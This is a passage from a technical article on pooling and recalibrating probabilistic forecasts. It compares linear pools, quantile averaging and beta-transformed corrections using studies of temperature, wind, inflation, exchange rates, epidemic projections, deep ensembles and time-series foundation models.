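The corrections also lowered the weight of the third forecaster, the sharpest, from 0.53 in the linear pool to 0.46 and 0.45 in the corrected ones. This makes sense because the corrections can remove the extra width that comes from disagreement between forecasters, so the weights don't have to limit that disagreement as much.

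Gneiting and Ranjan also used real forecasts of the next-but-one day's maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. A regional weather model ran eight times, with starting conditions from eight sources. The researchers turned each run into a normal distribution by correcting its bias and fitting a standard deviation. They estimated the pools on 500 days from January 2006 to August 2007 and tested them on 559 days up to June 2009:

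| Method | PIT variance | Root mean variance | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 0.069 | 2.00 | 2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.057 | 2.15 | 2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.070 | 1.79 | 1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.072 | 1.77 | 1.960 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.070 | 1.80 | 1.963 |

The spread adjustment was 0.77. Both beta parameters were 1.467, which turns the pool's central 81% interval into a 90% interval. Here the correction improved the score by about 0.05, more than the 0.03 that pooling gained over the best single run.

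Bayesian model averaging did nearly as well without a separate correction. It estimates the weights and a common standard deviation for the components together, so it can make the components narrower to offset the widening from pooling. The common standard deviation was 1.57, while the separately fitted ones ranged from 1.96 to 2.21. All three narrower forecasts were still somewhat too wide on the test days. The single forecasts were also too wide in that period, with PIT variances of 0.067 to 0.074, so a correction fitted to the earlier days was too small.

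Correcting the pool brought almost no benefit in the third test, on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. One component modelled how volatility changes from day to day, and the other modelled the average return but assumed constant volatility. With 4,133 days of training data, the volatility model received 82% of the weight. The linear pool's PIT variance on 4,298 later days was 0.079, close to neutral, and both corrections improved its logarithmic score by only 0.001. A single model that included both features scored another 0.003 better.

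### Training data and overfitting

A correction adds parameters that forecasters have to estimate from past cases. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool may be better when training data are scarce, citing a simulation study by Clements and Harvey.

Cunen and colleagues tested this with simulated forecasts of the date of the first hard freeze. They fitted the beta-transformed and Gaussian pools, with three parameters each, to either 1,000 or 20 past years. The linear pool was too wide in both cases. The other two were close to calibrated with 1,000 years but too narrow with 20. Replacing the outer normal CDF in the Gaussian pool with the CDF of a Student t distribution, which has thicker tails, greatly improved its calibration.

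In their simulations, when one source was much more informative than the other and only 20 years of data were available, every combination scored worse than the better source alone, and the complex methods scored worst.

The real data covered 103 locations, with 19 training years for each forecast. These are the average scores, which are equivalent to the CRPS up to a scale factor, so lower is better:

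| Method | Forecasts corrected before pooling | Raw forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Linear pool | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Gaussian pool, three parameters | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Beta-transformed pool, three parameters | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

When the researchers had already corrected the forecasts' bias and spread, the linear pool performed best, and the three-parameter pools did worse than the historical record. On raw forecasts, only the beta-transformed pool did better than the historical record. The extra parameters helped only when the forecasts still had a large error to correct.

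This suggests correcting the components first when they have clear faults. Gneiting and Ranjan also think this order may help when the components are all too wide, all too narrow or very different in dispersion, and some of their unpublished simulations support it. The pool still needs correcting if the corrected components disagree, but one parameter may then be enough.

Another protection is to pull the estimates towards a safe default. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, do this for the weights of a linear pool. They start from a prior distribution over the weights and multiply it by exp(−ηnS), where S is the pool's average score on n past cases and η controls how quickly the data outweigh the prior. They suggest that pulling any estimate towards equal weights may be useful. The parameters of a correction can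 be pulled in the same way towards the values that leave the pool unchanged.

### How much a correction can gain

In a November 2026 paper, Wu and Griffin treat every correction of a finished pool as an increasing function τ that turns the pool's CDF F into τ(F). The beta transformation is one such function. The corrected density is the original density multiplied by the slope of τ, so the correction adds log τ′(u) to an outcome's logarithmic score, where u is the outcome's PIT value under the original pool. In their convention, a higher score is better.

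The best map for recalibrating the pool is the CDF of its PIT values. If outcomes land in the middle half of the pool 75% of the time, the map should give that region 75% of the probability. The largest possible average gain in log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution, so we can estimate it from the PIT histogram before we choose a correction.

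In the example with Y = X₁ + X₂, the pool's PIT histogram is a triangle, and the largest gain from a single fixed map is log 2 − ½, or 0.193. That map flattens the histogram, but the corrected forecast is still uncertain about Y, which someone who saw both X₁ and X₂ would know exactly. If the pool is already nearly calibrated, the possible gain is close to zero, and the loss from errors in estimating the map can easily exceed it.

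The beta map has two parameters and can't correct a PIT histogram with several peaks. Wu and Griffin also use a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, which can correct such a histogram. In their simulations, no beta map passed the tests of uniformity when the histogram had two or three peaks, while a fixed spline passed most of them. The spline needs 3K + 1 parameters for K pieces, or 13 for four pieces.

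### Corrections that change over time

A correction fitted to past forecasts can be right on average but wrong in the current period, because the pool's weights have shifted, the forecasters have changed their methods, or the outcomes have become more volatile. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time in two ways.

The first is a filter that updates the map after every outcome, shifting its parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. Five filters run in parallel, from one that never changes the map to one that adapts quickly, and the method gives more weight to those that have done well recently. The second adds a small neural network that sets an initial map from the shape of the current forecast, including its width, skewness and tails. The network can adjust the map as soon as the pool widens, whereas a filter needs several surprising outcomes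 to adjust.

They compared these methods with a static map, re-estimated regularly from all past PIT values, in seven simulated settings. The filter alone did worse than the static map in six of them. In the two settings with a constant error, its logarithmic score was worse by 0.015 to 0.021 per period because it kept adjusting to noise. It did clearly better when the forecasters alternated between long periods of close agreement and strong disagreement. The pool was then too narrow in some periods and too wide in others, so a static map estimated from all of them made almost no correction. Compared with the static map, the filter alone gained 0.072 to 0.091, and the network and filter together gained 0.094 to 0.118.

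The network had an especially large advantage just after the forecasters began to disagree. Its gain rose to about 0.2 in the first period, while the filter and the static map gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods. However, the adaptive maps could make the corrected PIT values more dependent on one another over time, because each update depends on recent PIT values. A calibrated sequence of one-step forecasts should avoid this dependence.

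The gains on real data were much smaller. Wu and Griffin pooled 32 statistical models of monthly exchange rates between the US dollar and nine other currencies, using data from June 1990 to July 2020. The pool was close to calibrated for most currencies, so there was little to correct. Every significant change in the logarithmic score was a loss. The static spline worsened the score by about 0.04 per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar.

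They also tried the corrections on Bayesian predictive synthesis, a more elaborate way of combining the same 32 models. Its 90% intervals contained up to 96% of the outcomes, so its forecasts were too wide. The adaptive beta maps improved its logarithmic score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen by up to 0.05 per month.

For US inflation, they pooled four models and forecast each quarter from 1961 to 2014. The raw pool tended to predict too much inflation and failed three of the four uniformity tests. All six corrected pools passed all four tests, but their logarithmic scores barely changed. The static beta map gained 0.032 per quarter and the adaptive beta maps gained 0.026 to 0.029. The static spline, which fitted 13 parameters to at most 150 past PIT values, lost 0.045, but the loss was not statistically significant. The clearest improvement was in the 95% intervals. The beta filter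 improved their score, which penalizes both width and misses, by about 9%.

A stale correction can make forecasts worse. In a shorter evaluation over 100 quarters, a test of uniformity no longer rejected the raw pool. The static maps, fitted to earlier errors, still corrected it, which lowered the logarithmic score by 0.068 per quarter for the beta map and 0.133 for the spline. The beta filter had a gain of 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero.

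Forecasters can also limit staleness by giving old cases less weight when they estimate a correction. Wadsworth and Niemi do this for pooling weights with a discount factor of 0.98 per period, so a forecast from 34 periods ago counts about half as much as the latest one. But discounting reduces the effective number of training cases. With a factor of 0.98, all past cases together never count for more than 50 cases at full weight, which is few for a correction with 13 parameters.

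## What has pooling done to real forecasts?

Pooling real forecasts has usually improved their average score, but its effect on calibration has depended on how wide the forecasts were. The extra spread corrected forecasts that were too narrow, but made the pool underconfident when the forecasts were already wide enough. Even then, the pool often scored well because its centre was better.

### European winters, three and four weeks ahead

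Le Coz and colleagues pooled forecasts from four weather models, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), and the national weather services of Canada and South Korea. They used 90 four-week forecasts for European land from the winters of 2016 to 2022 and averaged the results by week. They looked at temperature near the ground, wind speed at 10 metres, and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which describes the large-scale weather pattern.

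Before pooling, they corrected the mean and variance of each model's forecasts by comparing its forecasts for past dates with MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of past weather. They chose MERRA-2 partly because its underlying circulation model differs from all four forecasting models. Using ECMWF's own reconstruction might have made the ECMWF model look better than it was.

The ensembles had between 21 and 51 members. NCEP and the Korean service run few members, but daily, so the researchers merged runs from consecutive days, which gave 48 and 32 members. Each model got a weight of ¼, so a member of the smallest ensemble counted about 2.4 times as much as a member of the largest. Weights optimized for the CRPS brought little improvement on some measures and slightly worsened others, so the published results use equal weights.

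The benchmark was climatology, a forecast made of the observed values for the same date in the previous 30 years. The researchers compared each forecast with it in three ways:

- the average CRPS relative to climatology's
- the share of forecasts with a better CRPS than climatology's
- the share of "critical failures", forecasts with a CRPS more than twice as large as climatology's.

Both the linear pool and the Wasserstein barycenter, which averages the models by moving their members, beat each individual model on all three measures and for all three weather variables. The gain over the best model was sometimes small. ECMWF was the best model for temperature and wind, and neither combination's average CRPS was significantly better than ECMWF's for temperature. For wind speed, two or three of the four models (depending on the week) were worse than climatology on average, but adding them to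 the others improved the CRPS significantly. The combinations also had almost half as many critical failures as ECMWF for wind speed.

Le Coz and colleagues then left ECMWF out. The three remaining models had little or no skill for wind speed on their own, but their pool had about the same average CRPS as ECMWF and fewer critical failures. A pool of weaker models can therefore match a much better model if the weaker models make different mistakes.

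The linear pool and the Wasserstein barycenter have the same mean, so they differ only in how they represent uncertainty. Their average CRPS values were similar. The Wasserstein barycenter beat climatology significantly more often than the linear pool, which came second.

A forecast can score better than another on most occasions without being better on average. If outcomes follow N(0,1), normal forecasts centred at 0 with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.22 have the same average CRPS, 0.570, but the narrower one scores better about 59% of the time. It scores slightly better when the outcome is near the centre and worse by a larger margin when the outcome is far away. A similar effect probably explains part of the weather result. However, the Wasserstein barycenter did not have more critical failures than the linear pool, so its narrower forecasts did little harm on the worst days.

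The example also shows that the CRPS depends little on width. A forecast with the right standard deviation would have an average CRPS of 0.564, and a standard deviation about 20% too large or too small raises that average by only 1%. Two combinations can therefore have nearly equal scores but clearly different calibration.

### Too wide over Scandinavia, too narrow over the Mediterranean

Le Coz and colleagues checked the width of the forecasts with the spread-skill ratio, which is the standard deviation of the ensemble divided by the root mean square error of its mean. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that the forecasts are too wide. In the earlier example with Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, the ratio is 1 for each forecaster, 1.29 for the linear pool, and 1.15 for the quantile average.

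All four models' temperature forecasts were too wide over Scandinavia, where the Canadian model had the largest excess and the Korean one the smallest, and too narrow over the Mediterranean. So the correction before pooling had not given the models the right spread everywhere. Both combinations had the same pattern, but the linear pool was more overdispersed where the forecasts were too wide and less underdispersed where they were too narrow. The two combinations have the same mean and therefore the same error, so the difference in the ratio comes entirely from their spread. Only the linear pool's spread includes the variance of the model means.

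So the same pool, with the same weights, improved calibration in one part of Europe and worsened it in another. For temperature, the areas where the Wasserstein barycenter improved most on ECMWF's CRPS included Scandinavia, and the map for the linear pool was very similar. The linear pool was least well calibrated there, but its better centre more than made up for its excess width.

### What the referees objected to

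In a published review of Le Coz and colleagues' paper, the first of two anonymous referees was sceptical of the Wasserstein barycenter. The referee wrote that weather centres often use several models to get more spread, so one could argue that reducing the spread "defeats the purpose of using multiple models". Less spread is desirable only if the pooled ensemble is too wide, and in that case simpler methods could probably have achieved the same gain, such as fitting a parametric distribution to the ensemble or correcting each member separately.

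The referee also questioned the measure of critical failures. An ensemble whose spread is always close to average rarely gets a very bad CRPS, so it does well on this measure, but it also gives less extreme probabilities and may be worse at warning of extreme events. The referee asked for measures that test whether forecasts detect unusual weather. The published paper doesn't include any, because 90 forecasts are too few to evaluate extremes. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the narrower combination would miss more cold spells or storms, which matter most to many users.

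The referee also objected to the split between "initial-condition uncertainty" (the average variance within the models) and "model uncertainty" (the variance of their means), pointing out that the methods separate the two only under simplifying assumptions and that some model errors aren't systematic. An error that appears in only some of a model's runs widens that model's ensemble, so it is counted as initial-condition uncertainty. In the published version, the discussion presents the split as conditional on an assumption, and the conclusion refers to "model systematic error".

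The second referee recommended publication after minor revisions, but noted that the Wasserstein barycenter isn't universally better and asked whether its members are physically possible, since no model produced them. The referee also suggested that this could be an advantage, because every model has its own biases and a member outside all the ensembles is not bound to any of them. Le Coz and colleagues replied that "in no way do we claim that the Wasserstein barycenter is universally advantageous" and presented it as an alternative tool for exploring ensembles from several models.

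### Two forecasts of US inflation

Krüger pooled two joint forecasts of US inflation in the consumer price index and the GDP price index, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and one from a statistical model. The survey forecast was a distribution made by adding 40 of the survey's past errors to its average answer. The statistical model was a Bayesian vector autoregression that predicts each series from the recent past of both and lets their volatility change over time. The test covered forecasts of the current quarter and of the quarter one year ahead.

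Disagreement usually contributed little to the pool's width. On average it made up 7% of the equal-weight pool's entropy for the current quarter and 3% for one year ahead. The two large exceptions for the current quarter were the fourth quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, when the share was 46.6%, and the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it was 52.4%. In these quarters, the pool's entropy was about 1.9 and 2.1 times the average entropy of its components.

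Both times, the survey predicted lower inflation than the model did, and the survey was right. Its respondents knew what had happened during the quarter, while the model only had data up to the previous one. The disagreement was a correct sign that something unusual was happening. But the pool gave half its weight to a forecast based on older data, and a user who knew this had good reason to prefer the survey. One year ahead, the two forecasts nearly agreed even in these quarters, since current news is little help in predicting inflation that far away.

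These are the average energy scores, the version of the CRPS for several quantities, from 1998 onwards. Lower is better:

| Forecast | Current quarter (103 cases) | One year ahead (95 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| Statistical model | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Linear pool, weights estimated from past scores | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Linear pool, weights that also depend on current disagreement | 1.11 | 1.74 |

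The survey was the best forecast for the current quarter and the worst for one year ahead, and the opposite was true of the model. The equal-weight pool was never the best, but it came close to the better component at both horizons. The differences between the three pools were not statistically significant. The estimated weights came from only 16 past quarters.

For the current quarter, the two forecasts' scores average 1.285 and the equal-weight pool scored 1.19, so the score identity gives an average disagreement of about 0.095. The pool's score is lowest with almost no weight on the statistical model, because that model's score was worse than the survey's by 0.37 and the divergence between the two forecasts was only about 0.38. This explains why the pool with estimated weights did exactly as well as the survey alone.

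Krüger tested calibration by comparing each pool's average score with its average entropy, and found no evidence of miscalibration at either horizon. For the equal-weight pool of current-quarter forecasts, the test statistic was −0.01, so the two averages were nearly equal. Since pooling removes overconfidence equal to twice the average disagreement, the components must have been overconfident by about 0.19 on average, or 15% of their score. The pool's extra width almost exactly offset this overconfidence. But this is an average over 103 quarters, and the test could easily miss a moderate error in either direction.

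### Exchange rates from ten windows of the past

Krüger's second test concerned daily exchange rates between the US dollar and the Canadian dollar, the euro, the yen and the pound. Each of the ten components gave equal probability to the last M daily observations, with M from 250 (about one year) to 2,500 (about ten years). A short window adapts quickly to changes in volatility, and a long window gives more stable estimates. An equal-weight pool gives yesterday's observation about 29 times as much weight as the oldest one.

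Over 550 days from July 2023 to October 2025, the pools were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the pound under all three weighting methods Krüger used. With equal weights, the test statistics were −6.14 and −6.45, far beyond the usual threshold of −1.96. The pools were not significantly miscalibrated for the euro and the yen.

Pooling can't have caused most of this underconfidence. For the Canadian dollar, the CRPS was 0.1842 for the worst component and 0.1824 for the equal-weight pool. The average disagreement therefore can't exceed 0.0018, and pooling can have added at most 0.0036 of underconfidence, about 2% of the score. An effect that small would be hard to detect in 550 days. The forecasts from the individual windows must already have been too wide, and averaging doesn't remove a fault that all the components share. The windows may have included periods more volatile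 than the one being forecast.

The gains in score were small too. For the Canadian dollar, the best window, which was the shortest, scored 0.1811, and the pool with weights that depend on current disagreement scored 0.1799, significantly better than equal weights. But for point forecasts judged by squared error, equal weights tended to be better than both alternatives.

### Epidemics, where outcomes often can't settle the question

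A pool can be checked against outcomes only if it forecasts what will happen. Epidemiologists also make scenario projections of what would happen under certain assumptions, such as a school closure or a new virus variant. These assumptions are rarely met exactly, so there is usually no outcome to compare the projection with. Sometimes the decision is also due before enough data can arrive. Research teams have combined their models by averaging probabilities or quantiles, and by weighting models based on past performance.

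*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (2023) offers a way to choose between the linear pool and quantile averaging without outcome data, based on why the models differ. The linear pool suits models that describe alternative possible futures, while quantile averaging suits models that are noisy estimates of a single distribution. Someone who knows how the teams built the models can judge which description fits better.

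The choice between linear pooling and quantile averaging can matter a great deal for a decision. The paper's illustration uses two projections of case numbers, with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean but a standard deviation of 12.7. If a clinic can handle 125 cases, the probability of exceeding its capacity is 8.2% under the linear pool and 2.3% under quantile averaging. Whether the clinic prepares for overflow could depend on this difference.

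In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams projected the same outbreak under different interventions. The variation between their models was similar to or larger than the variation within any one of them. Individual models tended to capture less than half of the aggregate's uncertainty, measured by the interquartile range. Pooling doesn't always widen the interquartile range, so such a low share suggests that the models disagreed strongly about where the outcome would fall.

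The aggregate also showed a risk that the median did not. For a county with 200 hospital beds, the median peak number of hospital patients was about the same for a two-week intervention as for remaining closed, but the chance of having more patients than beds was 34% for the two-week intervention and 11% for remaining closed.

The study interprets the narrower individual projections in light of earlier findings that experts are usually overconfident. The projections may well be too narrow, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because an aggregate that includes the differences between models will tend to be wider than the individual projections even if each of them is calibrated. We would need outcomes to check this, and the figures compare the models only with their aggregate.

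### Neural networks that differ only by chance

Machine-learning researchers often train the same neural network several times from different random starting values and combine the results, which they call a deep ensemble. The usual method has been the linear pool, following a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and others. In 2022, Schulz and Lerch tested whether quantile averaging would be better. They used three types of network:

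- one that outputs the parameters of a distribution such as the normal
- one that outputs a flexible quantile function
- one that outputs a histogram.

The first comparison used simulated data, with 6,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, and each simulation was repeated 50 times. In one scenario, the outcomes were normally distributed and the networks that output a normal distribution were already close to calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between the average network and the ideal forecast, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. The histogram networks' forecasts were much too wide. Neither method corrected this, but a version of quantile averaging that also rescales the result did.

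Some of the difference between 12.5% and 2.5% may come from how the researchers computed the scores. They evaluated the linear pool with 1,000 random draws. The quantile average of normal distributions is itself normal, so a formula gives its CRPS without any draws. Using random draws raises the CRPS by, on average, the forecast's entropy divided by the number of draws, which is 0.1% of the entropy here. This penalty is usually negligible, but if the average network's CRPS is within 1% of the ideal forecast's, the penalty is a tenth or more of the gap between them.

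In another scenario, the outcomes were skewed, but the first type of network could output only normal distributions. The linear pool beat quantile averaging, even though its intervals were the widest and contained the outcome too often. This is probably because a mixture of normals can be skewed, while averaging normal quantile functions always gives a normal distribution.

Schulz and Lerch also used real data on hourly wind gusts in Germany, forecast up to 18 hours ahead. They trained 100 networks of each type and pooled between 2 and 40 of them. The linear pool improved the CRPS by up to 1.6% over the average network for the first two types. Quantile averaging did better for all three types, and the best versions also corrected for bias. Among the combinations of the first two types, the one with the lowest interval coverage came closest to the intended 90.5%, so the intervals from the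 others, including the linear pool, contained the observed value too often. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 networks, and adding more than 20 helped little.

The networks in such an ensemble have the same structure and are trained on the same data, so the differences between them are due to chance. The argument for quantile averaging applies to such differences, and Schulz and Lerch recommend the method only in this situation. If the forecasts come from different models or different data, they think a linear pool may represent the possible scenarios better. They also cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that found linear pools of deep ensembles to be miscalibrated and advised correcting the pool after combining the forecasts.

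### Time-series foundation models

The newest comparison uses large pretrained models that can forecast a series they have never seen. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) try to improve such a model's forecasts without retraining it. They give it up to 51 altered versions of the same history, for example with the oldest part or the seasonal patterns removed. They test each version on earlier stretches of the data, where the outcome is known, and keep up to three that did better than the unaltered history. The final forecast is an equal-weight average of the original forecast and the forecasts from the versions they kept.

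They tried several ways of averaging on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, using Amazon's model Chronos-2. The first score measures the error of the median forecast, and lower is better for both:

| Method | Scaled absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast only | 0.7043 | 0.4830 |
| Quantile averaging | 0.6978 | 0.4780 |
| Linear pool | 0.6975 | 0.4778 |
| Linear pool if the forecasts disagree strongly, quantile averaging otherwise | 0.6996 | 0.4796 |

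The linear pool and quantile averaging both improved the CRPS by about 1%, with a difference of 0.04% between them. The fourth method switches between the two for each forecast, based on a measure of disagreement much like D. Its average gain was smaller, but it improved the scaled error on 63 tasks and worsened it on 29, while the linear pool improved it on 55 and worsened it on 38.

A tie isn't surprising here, because all the forecasts come from one model applied to the same series and probably have similar centres. The model also outputs only nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level, which leaves out the tails, where a mixture differs most from a quantile average. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the original forecasts were too narrow.

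In Choudhry and colleagues' experiments, the choice of forecasts to average mattered far more than the averaging method. Averaging all the altered versions without testing them first made the scaled error 5% worse. Choosing two at random made it 4.8% worse and the CRPS 10.7% worse. The score identity guarantees that a linear pool scores better than its components do on average, but bad components can make that average much worse than the original forecast's score. With tested components, the linear pool improved the scores of all four models on all three benchmarks. The gain in CRPS, or in a similar quantile score on one benchmark, was 0.2% to 4.6%.

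### When the wider pool helped and when it hurt

The extra width from pooling improved calibration when the components were overconfident by roughly twice their disagreement. The inflation forecasts met this condition almost exactly. The temperature forecasts over the Mediterranean were too narrow, so the extra width helped. The exchange-rate windows for the Canadian dollar and the temperature forecasts over Scandinavia were already too wide before pooling, and pooling can't correct that. The raw ensembles in the Swiss wind study by Allen and colleagues were too narrow, and equal-weight pooling didn't widen them enough.

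How much this matters depends on how far the forecasts disagree. Suppose the gap between two equally wide normal forecasts is pure noise and the truth is a normal distribution of the same width, centred halfway between them. The linear pool's excess width then raises the CRPS by about 0.4% if the forecasts are one standard deviation apart, and by 19% if they are three apart. Most of the real forecasts above were probably nearer to the first case, at least on average. That would explain why the linear pool and its rivals so often had nearly the same CRPS and differed instead in coverage and spread-skill ratios.

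When forecasts are far apart, whether the pool's extra width is useful depends on why they disagree. Networks that differ in their random starting values disagree because of noise, and widening the forecast for that reason makes it worse. Weather models with different physics, or epidemic models with different assumptions about behaviour, may disagree because nobody knows which is right, and a narrow forecast halfway between them could miss what happens. In the inflation forecasts of 2008 and 2020, the survey and the model disagreed because the survey had newer information, so giving the survey more weight was better than using either the wide pool or a narrow average.
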